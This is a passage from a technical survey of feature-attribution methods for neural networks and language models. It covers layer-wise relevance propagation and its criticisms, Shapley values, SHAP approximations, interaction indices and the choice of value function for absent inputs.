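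### Why the heatmaps converge

The cause is the ban on negative shares. Under this rule, passing relevance down one layer means multiplying the relevance vector by a matrix whose entries are all zero or positive. Take a layer with two units in which each unit gives 0.6 of its relevance to one input and 0.4 to the other:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one class starts with all its relevance on the first unit and another class with all of it on the second. Over three such layers, their relevances become

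$$(1, 0) \to (0.6, 0.4) \to (0.52, 0.48) \to (0.504, 0.496)$$

$$(0, 1) \to (0.4, 0.6) \to (0.48, 0.52) \to (0.496, 0.504)$$

Each layer averages the relevance a little more, so the difference between the classes shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. A long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^T$ for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Whatever relevance vector $v$ enters at the top, the result is

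$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

This is always the same vector $c$ multiplied by some number, which the usual rescaling of heatmaps removes. The theorem excludes layers in which some pairs of units share no inputs, so convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each unit covers only a small patch of the image.

To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues propagated pairs of random relevance vectors back through the network and tracked the angle between them. Even in a six-layer network, the median cosine similarity for this rule exceeded 0.999999 (1 means the same direction).

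Negative shares can prevent convergence. If each unit gives 2 to one input and −1 to the other, the difference between the two classes triples at every layer instead of shrinking. But allowing some negative shares is not enough. Heatmaps still converged with the popular setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, and larger values prevented convergence but made the heatmaps noisy. The 0-rule's heatmaps don't converge because the rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also avoids convergence. It propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

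When LRP used the 0-rule in the last, fully connected layers of the image network VGG-16 and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers below, the heatmaps responded to the class, but only by brightening or dimming whole regions. The detail within each region still came from the converged part. On ResNet-50 the combination did not solve the problem. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a different fix, in which labels compete. The method combines information from every label's score and zeroes out features it classes as irrelevant. With this change, LRP passes the randomisation tests.

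The strength of this objection depends on the propagation rule. AttnLRP and CP-LRP use the ε-rule in the linear layers of language models, and the convergence theorem does not cover this rule because its shares can be negative.

### How much a randomisation test can prove

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of LRP's inventors, argues against using these tests to rank methods. Several LRP variants and guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods under randomisation, but much better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured the fall in the network's output.

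They give several reasons for this reversal. The tests give higher scores to heatmaps that change more, and pure noise changes completely, so they overrate noisy methods. Randomising a layer may also leave the network's behaviour largely intact. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past each block unchanged, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful heatmap should stay similar too. Strong activations also tend to dominate regardless of the random weights that follow. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size, their theorem implies at most about a 3% chance that the weaker group's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger group.

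*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) tested seven explanation methods by randomising a network's last layer and comparing the explanations before and after. Leave-one-out had the highest rank correlation between the old and new explanations, 0.49, compared with 0.30 for gradients. Leave-one-out scores depend only on the network's outputs, so a moderately high similarity can't prove that a method ignores the network.

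*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes failed sanity checks to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a saliency map may highlight it for both a trained and a random network, and for the trained network this would be correct. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that avoid this problem, such as pairs of photographs in which only one determines the label. For example, an espresso next to a baboon is labelled "espresso". Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the check. Yona and Greenfeld did not test LRP, and their result suggests that passing is only weak evidence that a method is good.

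These replies are convincing arguments against ranking explanation methods by randomisation tests. They don't explain the cat and spaniel example, which involved no randomisation and changed only the class being explained. Binder and colleagues also accept the test as a pass-or-fail check, and they illustrate their argument with LRP rules that include negative contributions. The finding against using $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ throughout a deep network therefore stands.

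### What deep Taylor decomposition leaves open

A rule can fail despite having a mathematical derivation. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines the central choice in the derivation, the root point around which each Taylor expansion is made. A ReLU network is linear within any region of inputs that activate the same units, but its slope can change abruptly at the region's border. A first-order expansion is therefore reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, and these regions can be tiny in deep networks.

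The standard rules don't ensure that the root point stays in the input's region. Sixt and Landgraf computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small random network with three layers. Under the γ-rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is a necessary condition for lying in its region. In another check, 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same output as the input, so the expansion had no difference to explain. Results from an untrained network are enough to refute a guarantee, but they don't show how often trained networks violate the condition.

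Suppose one does choose valid root points. If they stay constant while the input moves slightly, Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole recursive procedure reduces to

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the root point and $f(\tilde{x})$ is 0. With $\tilde{x} = 0$ this is gradient times input, the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the theory permits almost anything. A single activation $a$ with slope $c$ and root point $r(a)$ shows why. Its relevance and the slope that the next step down uses are

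$$R(a) = c\,(a - r(a)), \qquad R'(a) = c\,(1 - r'(a))$$

The slope halves if the root point moves half as fast as $a$ and changes sign if it moves twice as fast. The theory does not limit $r'(a)$, so a suitable choice of root point can justify any explanation.

One can reply that this removes an argument for LRP without showing that any rule is wrong. A rule may work well even if its derivation fails, and experiments can test whether it does. But rules must be chosen by how well they reflect what the network does. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP that recommends asking people what kind of explanation they find most understandable, which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

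Checking whether heatmaps highlight the right object can also mislead. Arras, Osman and Samek tested the $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ rule on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about pictures of simple objects, and found that the rule's heatmaps highlighted the object in question particularly well. They suggested that convergence might matter only in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type and for a different question. The heatmaps changed with the question but hardly at all with the answer. This network combines the question with the image features before its later layers, so the question can influence the heatmap even though those layers cannot. If someone retrained the last layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmap would still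 highlight the right object.

### The same function, multiplied in a different order

Another objection applies directly to transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. The paper's example is the function $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where $y = 24$.

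If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, then under AttnLRP's half rule $x_3$ receives 12 and the product $x_1 x_2$ receives 12, which splits into 6 and 6. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, then $x_1$ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. Treating the calculation as a single product of three factors gives a third answer:

| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
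| Half rule on $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half rule on $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal split among three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, with 0 for absence | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Leave-one-out gives the same scores for both groupings because it uses only the function's outputs. These scores sum to 72, not to the output being explained, so no method that conserves relevance can match them here.

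The effect also appears in a trained network. You et al. built two image classifiers with the same weights and a simplified form of attention that has no softmax. One multiplied the query, key and value matrices as $(QK^T)V$ and the other as $Q(K^T V)$, which gives the same result. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, and its scores for the two agreed perfectly. However, those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so satisfying the requirement doesn't guarantee that a method predicts the effects of removing parts of the input.

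LRP can reasonably explain two networks differently when they reach the same output by different strategies, since an explanation of a network's inner workings should depend on those workings. But the order of multiplication is hardly a strategy. A better defence of LRP is that ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two products, which rules out this regrouping. You et al. only infer that standard attention may have a similar problem. They suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single operations, as the equal three-way split does for the product, but they have not built such a method.

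### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues also compared the methods on BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They masked one token at a time to obtain leave-one-out scores, then computed each method's correlation with these scores for every text and averaged the results. They also ran the same kind of deletion test as Achtibat and colleagues, with removals in both orders of relevance. SST consists of short texts and IMDB of longer reviews. Higher is better in every column:

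| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network. On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP is slightly ahead on deletion. The two measures no longer conflict on IMDB, where CP-LRP leads on deletion and both methods correlate almost equally with leave-one-out. So the larger advantage that AttnLRP had on film reviews in the 2024 experiments with LLaMa 2 doesn't carry over to this model.

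You et al. attribute the difference in correlation mainly to AttnLRP's softmax rule. The rule relies on the slope of the softmax at the actual input, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. They replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in selected layers. On SST, doing this in the first six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29, and doing it in the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above full CP-LRP. Changing layer 10 alone gave 0.32, the highest result for a single layer. Several of the middle and late layers spread their attention rather evenly. Removing one token from a flat distribution barely changes the weights of the others, which would explain why CP-LRP works well there despite treating the weights as constants. The experiment can't completely isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also drops the half rule for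 attention weights and values.

AttnLRP's lead on SST deletion comes entirely from removing the most relevant tokens first, where it scores 0.05 and CP-LRP scores 0.22 (lower is better). CP-LRP is better at identifying tokens the model can do without. A deletion test removes many tokens together and may change the attention pattern considerably, so relevance that passes through the attention weights could be more useful there than for predicting the effect of removing a single token. Using AttnLRP's treatment of attention in the first two layers and CP-LRP's in the other ten gave a correlation of 0.53 and a deletion score of 0.95 on SST, both better than either method alone. On IMDB, the same mixture was no better than CP-LRP on deletion.

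Leave-one-out is itself a questionable standard because it undercounts inputs that can replace each other and overcounts inputs that need each other. In the toy network at (1,1), either input is enough to keep the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both inputs 0. In the three-factor product, every input is necessary, so it gives each one the entire output. A method could therefore disagree with leave-one-out for good reasons. The last row of the table suggests that this matters in practice. On long reviews, which probably repeat the same judgement in several ways, leave-one-out's deletion score is less than half that of either LRP method. Part of that gap may arise because the IMDB deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out scored tokens individually.

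The best support for LRP still comes from deletion tests. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masked genes in the input of three models of cell data, two of them built on language models, and LRP scored higher than the other explanation methods on all three. This result supports using relevance to rank inputs for removal as a group. Running the model once more without a particular word shows whether that word was necessary.

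## Shapley values: averaging over removals

Leave-one-out removes one word while all the others stay in place. The Shapley value also measures the word's effect when some or all of the others are missing, and averages the results. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff and must divide it.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Shapley values with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in profit when they arrive. The credit depends on the order, because if two people have the same skill, the second to arrive may add little. An employee's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

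Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ for the profit of a subset $S$, called a coalition. Then the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $i$. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each one-player coalition, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players.

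To explain a neural network, one treats its inputs as the players and its output as the profit. The value function $v(S)$ is then the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The leave-one-out effect is the term of the sum in which $S$ contains all the other inputs, and it has weight $1/n$.

### What the axioms settle

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff meets four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, much as conservation does in LRP. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who changes no coalition's value. Additivity requires that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of their shares in those two.

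The proof is short. Any game is a sum of elementary games, each of which pays a fixed amount $c_T$ (possibly negative) when all members of one group $T$ are present, and otherwise pays nothing. In an elementary game, everyone outside $T$ is a null player and gets 0. Symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes each share $c_T/|T|$. Additivity then fixes the shares in the full game:

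$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

Additivity is also useful in practice because the Shapley values for a logit difference are the values for one logit minus the values for the other.

The theorem applies only after a value function has been chosen. A neural network normally receives all its inputs, and its definition doesn't determine what it would output if a word were "absent", so it is not a cooperative game by itself. Chen, Covert and colleagues survey 24 algorithms that differ in how they remove inputs and how they estimate the result. Two of them can compute Shapley values exactly and still disagree, because they use different value functions. The next section discusses the choice of what stands for absence.

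The theorem also does not prove that an explanation should satisfy the axioms. Efficiency is an obvious requirement when people divide money, but a list of scores can be informative without adding up to a particular total. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes semivalues, a wider family that satisfies the other axioms but need not satisfy efficiency. One member, the Banzhaf value, gives equal weight to every coalition of the other players. Suppose a review contains three words of praise, any one of which is enough to raise a model's score from 0 to 1. Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

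### The small network again

In the example network at (1,1), with 0 standing for absence, the coalition values are

$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \quad v(\{x_1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{x_2\}) = 1, \quad v(\{x_1, x_2\}) = 1$$

There are two orders. Whichever input arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 \big[v(\{x_1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12 \big[v(\{x_1, x_2\}) - v(\{x_2\})\big] = \tfrac12 (1) + \tfrac12 (0) = \tfrac12$$

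and the same for $x_2$. Leave-one-out uses only the second bracket, so it gives both inputs 0. The Shapley values are the pair (½, ½) from the faithfulness example, which is exact for removing both inputs but not for removing one.

At (1,0), both methods give 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The input $x_2$ already has the value that stands for absence, so it is a null player.

These calculations use only the network's inputs and outputs. Any other network with the same outputs would have the same Shapley values, so the order-of-multiplication problem that affects AttnLRP can't arise.

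### SHAP and its approximations

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning. They treat an explanation as a simple model in its own right:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of inputs, and $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They prove that the coefficients must be Shapley values if $g$ must match the model's output on the full input, give 0 to missing inputs, and be consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every context, the input's score must not fall. Like Shapley's theorem, this one holds only for a given way of turning a coalition into a model input.

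An older method, LIME, fits the same kind of additive model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs, but its weights are heuristic. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make such a regression return Shapley values, and called the result KernelSHAP. It minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z)\big]^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output for the coalition $z$ and $|z|$ is the number of inputs present. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces $g$ to be exact there. Very small and very large coalitions also get high weights because they isolate effects best. With ten inputs, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014.

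In the example network, each of the two single-member coalitions has a weight of ½. KernelSHAP therefore minimises $\tfrac12(1-\phi_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1-\phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$, and the solution is again (½, ½).

With many inputs, KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of coalitions. Permutation sampling instead draws random orders, adds the inputs one by one, and averages the changes. The changes in each order add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency with any number of orders, but individual scores can still be far off. In the example network, a single order gives $x_1$ either 1 or 0, and after $m$ orders the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. The error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the computation. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP reaches similar accuracy with fewer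 model runs than sampling each input's value separately.

DeepSHAP avoids most of these runs by using the network's structure. It builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee point out that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if its reference input represents the average input, the inputs are independent, and the network is linear. DeepSHAP calculates Shapley values for each small component of the network, divides them by the change in the component's inputs, and multiplies the resulting factors from layer to layer.

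The error lies in this multiplication, because exact values for the parts don't combine into exact values for the whole. One example is the function $\max(\min(a, b), c)$ with all three inputs equal to 1 and a reference of 0. The maximum splits its output equally between $c$ and $\min(a,b)$, and the minimum splits its half equally between $a$ and $b$, so the layerwise result is ¼, ¼ and ½ for $a$, $b$ and $c$. The Shapley values of the whole function are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, because $c$ raises the output in every order except the two in which it comes last.

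### Prompts as games

Applying Shapley values to a language model requires choosing the players and the payoff. Chen and Guo's *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses phrases as the players and the score from FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1, as the payoff. One example is a sentence about a company that reported strong earnings for this quarter. The baseline sentence omits "strong" and replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and "for this quarter" with "for this year". FinBERT scores the original 0.94 and the baseline −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the difference of 0.98.

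Shapley values depend on how the input is divided into players. If the three words of praise in the earlier example are separate players, each gets 1/3. If the first two are grouped as one phrase, the phrase gets 1/2 and the third word gets 1/2, although neither the review nor the model has changed. Tokens are the model's own units, but they don't always make good players. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) uses whole words as its main unit because tokenisation often splits a blood-pressure reading such as 68/40 into fragments. For long inputs, whole sentences or documents are often more practical.

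The payoff is harder to define for generated text, which is not a number, than for a classifier, where it can be the score of one class. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a newsletter post, describes computing a separate set of values for each output token, so a prompt of eight tokens and an answer of six need 48 values. One can also keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable it remains as parts of the prompt are removed. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) let the model write a new answer for each coalition and measure how similar its embedding is to that of the original answer. An embedding is a vector that a second model assigns to a text. This method does not need access to probabilities, but two answers that differ in one crucial word may have very similar embeddings.

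Even with a classifier, it matters whether the payoff is a probability or a logit, because near certainty a large loss of evidence lowers the probability only slightly. Delaunay gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, either of which would justify immediate treatment. Removing one lowers the log-odds (the logit in a two-way choice) from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

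### A million runs for twenty words

Twenty players form $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ coalitions, and each additional player doubles that number. Delaunay timed explanations that used 512 coalitions. They took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on fast models that return a decision in a single pass, about 15 seconds on a language model that scored one output token, and 4 to 41 minutes when that model generated longer answers. At the same rates, evaluating all coalitions of 20 words would take between 45 minutes and two hours on the fast models, more than eight hours when the language model scored one token, and 6 to 58 days when it generated longer answers.

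Language models add another difficulty because they usually sample each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues examined which axioms still hold under this randomness. In the Shapley formula, each intermediate coalition's value appears with a plus sign in some terms and a minus sign in others, and these terms cancel when all the scores are added up. If the model generates a new answer each time a coalition's value is needed, the values differ and no longer cancel, so efficiency fails. Storing one answer for each coalition and reusing it restores efficiency and greatly reduces the number of model calls.

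They also studied a method that needs less computation. It computes Shapley values within a short window of neighbouring inputs, keeping everything outside the window present, and then moves the window along. The last column below shows the results of their formulas for ten inputs.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls for 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer at every call | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
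| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of 3 inputs | No | No | Yes | At most 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Some of the "yes" entries are weaker than they look. The null-player property guarantees a zero score only for an input that never changed any measured answer. When every call produces a new random answer, even an irrelevant word will rarely meet this condition, so it usually gets a small score that is just noise. Storing the answers makes the scores add up, but the scores still describe one random draw, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may underestimate how variable the model is. Storing the average of several answers for each coalition would reduce the noise and preserve efficiency, but would take several times as many model calls.

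*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential computation by replacing the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The players are the tokens of a source text, and the payoff depends on whether the classifier predicts a given token of the answer. The method stores an embedding of the words before each source token. The classifier finds the stored contexts most similar to the context of the answer token, and the tokens that followed those contexts vote. A coalition's payoff is 1 if the vote favours the answer token and 0 otherwise. A known algorithm computes exact Shapley values for this classifier in a time that grows with the square of the number of tokens.

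Xiao and colleagues report 11–23% better accuracy than earlier methods at tracing individual answer tokens to their sources on two benchmarks. But the values are exact for the stand-in classifier, not for the language model. In their formula, a source token can raise the payoff only if it is identical to the answer token. The method is therefore good at finding the source of a copied name or number, but much less suited to explaining an answer the model inferred from differently worded evidence.

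### What one number per word hides

Suppose the output unit of the example network were on only when both inputs are on. The coalition values at (1,1) would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the Shapley values would still be ½ and ½. To distinguish the two cases we need the interaction between the inputs, which is how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$c_{\{1,2\}} = v(\{x_1, x_2\}) - v(\{x_1\}) - v(\{x_2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

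| Network at (1,1) | Shapley values | Leave-one-out | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Both inputs are necessary | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | +1 |

This is the amount $c_T$ from the uniqueness proof. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members and add up each member's shares, so the individual interactions are no longer visible in the result.

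*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words individually give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". This can happen if a model's score is, say, 0 without either word, −2 with only one of them, and 1 with both. Each word's Shapley value is then $\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12(3) = 0.5$. Both words look mildly positive, although either one alone makes the review negative. The explanation also omits the interaction between them, which is $1 - (-2) - (-2) + 0 = 5$.

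Interaction indices score groups of inputs as well as single ones, usually up to some maximum group size $d$. They differ in how they treat groups larger than $d$. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, divides each larger group's interaction equally among the groups of size $d$ that it contains. With $n$ inputs, the number of groups to score grows roughly as $n^d$, and Kang and colleagues note that existing comparisons of these indices stop at about 20 inputs.

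SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses a Fourier transform to express the model's outputs for all possible masks (choices of which inputs to hide) as a sum of simple patterns, one for each group of inputs. Most of the transform's coefficients should be close to 0. The masks SPEX runs are based on an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals, so it can find the large coefficients without trying every group. With 100 inputs, this still takes around 20,000 model runs.

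Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. They observed that when a group of words interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. For the strongest interactions they examined, more than 80% of the subgroups with one fewer member were also among the strongest. Decision trees naturally build up such nested combinations, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's outputs on a sample of masks and then extracts the interactions from them.

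The standard test of these methods is how well an explanation predicts the model's output when about half of the inputs are missing at random. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP scores below 0. Exact Shapley values can also score below 0, even in a simple case. If any one of three words is enough for an output of 1, the additive model predicts 1/3 with one word present and 2/3 with two, but the true output is 1 in both cases. Its $R^2$ over the eight combinations of present and missing words is about −0.9, and even the best additive model reaches only 0.43. Shapley values must add up to the full output, which makes them poor predictors when inputs are redundant.

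A fairer comparison is with the LASSO, a regression that fits one weight per input to the masked outputs. ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15–25% better than the LASSO on average across four datasets, which is good evidence that interactions matter in these tasks. This advantage depends on the model's interactions being few and nested. In simulations where interactions were sparse but not nested, the decision trees did worse.

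Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a wrong answer. They gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: those two, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that this combination triggered a memorised answer to the original puzzle. This is a more specific hypothesis than SHAP provides, and one could test it by rewording the story without the four words.

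Whether a method finds an interaction also depends on the payoff. Delaunay gave models artificial rules under which any one of several code words triggered a decision. Interaction scores computed from log-odds recovered the relation between pairs of code words in 89.3% to 100% of cases, compared with 57.1% to 82.1% for scores computed from probabilities. However, a list of four-word interactions with positive and negative signs is harder to understand than a sentence with a few highlighted words.

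### Explaining a model without its weights

Relevance propagation, probes and causal mediation all need access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies behind most leading models do not provide. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* argues that Shapley values and related methods are still the practical choice for ordinary users because they only require changing the prompt and observing the result. It also claims that research on how language models work internally has not delivered much for those users. That claim is open to dispute, but the argument about access does not depend on it.

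According to the post, some services give outside users no log-probabilities, and others give them only those of the most likely tokens. A user can still record whether the model gives the same answer, but the explanation is coarser because it misses changes in the model's confidence that don't change the answer. The post estimates that Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred calls, and a commercial service charges for each one.

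Using larger players keeps the number of runs manageable. If a long prompt is divided into eight passages, exact Shapley values require 256 runs, or a multiple of that if the answers vary between runs. The same runs can also be used to calculate the leave-one-out effects and all the interactions among the passages, so the analysis isn't limited to one number per passage.

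## What it means to remove an input

The toy network's two inputs each had a Shapley value of ½ at (1,1) only because absent inputs were set to 0. If absent inputs are set to 1 instead, removing an input changes nothing, and both values are 0. If an absent input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other input, both values are ⅛. The network, the input and the Shapley formula are the same in all three cases.

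Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different definitions of absence lead to very different attributions, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That result, the uniqueness theorem, is the usual argument for Shapley values.

### Three value functions

Let $x$ be the input to be explained, $S$ the set of inputs that are present, and $\bar S$ the set of absent ones. The three most common value functions are

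$$v_{\text{baseline}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{interventional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

One version takes the missing values from a fixed reference input $x'$, such as an all-black image. The interventional (or marginal) version draws them from the data regardless of the values present, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the outputs. The conditional (or observational) version draws only from cases that match the values present. Suppose a lender's model uses age and years of employment, and we hide the employment history of an applicant aged 20. The interventional version will sometimes fill in 30 years of work, while the conditional version uses only the work histories of other 20-year-olds.

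Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example in which the interventional and conditional versions disagree. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and the values 0 and 1 are equally likely. At the input (1,1), the results are:

| Absent inputs come from | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{x_1\})$ | $v(\{x_2\})$ | $v(\{x_1,x_2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
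|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All the data (interventional) | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Matching data (conditional) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The last two rows differ only in $v(\{x_2\})$. If we set $x_2$ to 1 and draw $x_1$ from all the data, the output is 1 half the time. If we instead learn that $x_2$ is 1, we know that $x_1$ is 1 too, so the output must be 1. The conditional value of $x_2$ is therefore

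$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12 (1 - 1) = \tfrac14$$

Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't violate the null-player axiom, even though it credits an input that the model ignores. The axiom applies to the game $v$, and $x_2$ changes the payoff in the conditional game. A property that an axiom guarantees for $v$ therefore doesn't automatically hold for $f$.

### The case for each reading

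Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version with the causal theory of Judea Pearl, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the model. Changing one entered number leaves the other entries as they were, whatever the causal relations among the real characteristics. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks a quantity that has been set,

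$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but to make it computable they assumed independent inputs, which turns it into the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional function is the right definition, and that attempts to approximate the conditional one more accurately make SHAP worse.

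Their experiments can't settle the matter. They used linear models and defined an input's true attribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For a linear model, this is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so the large errors of the conditional version only show how much the two versions differ.

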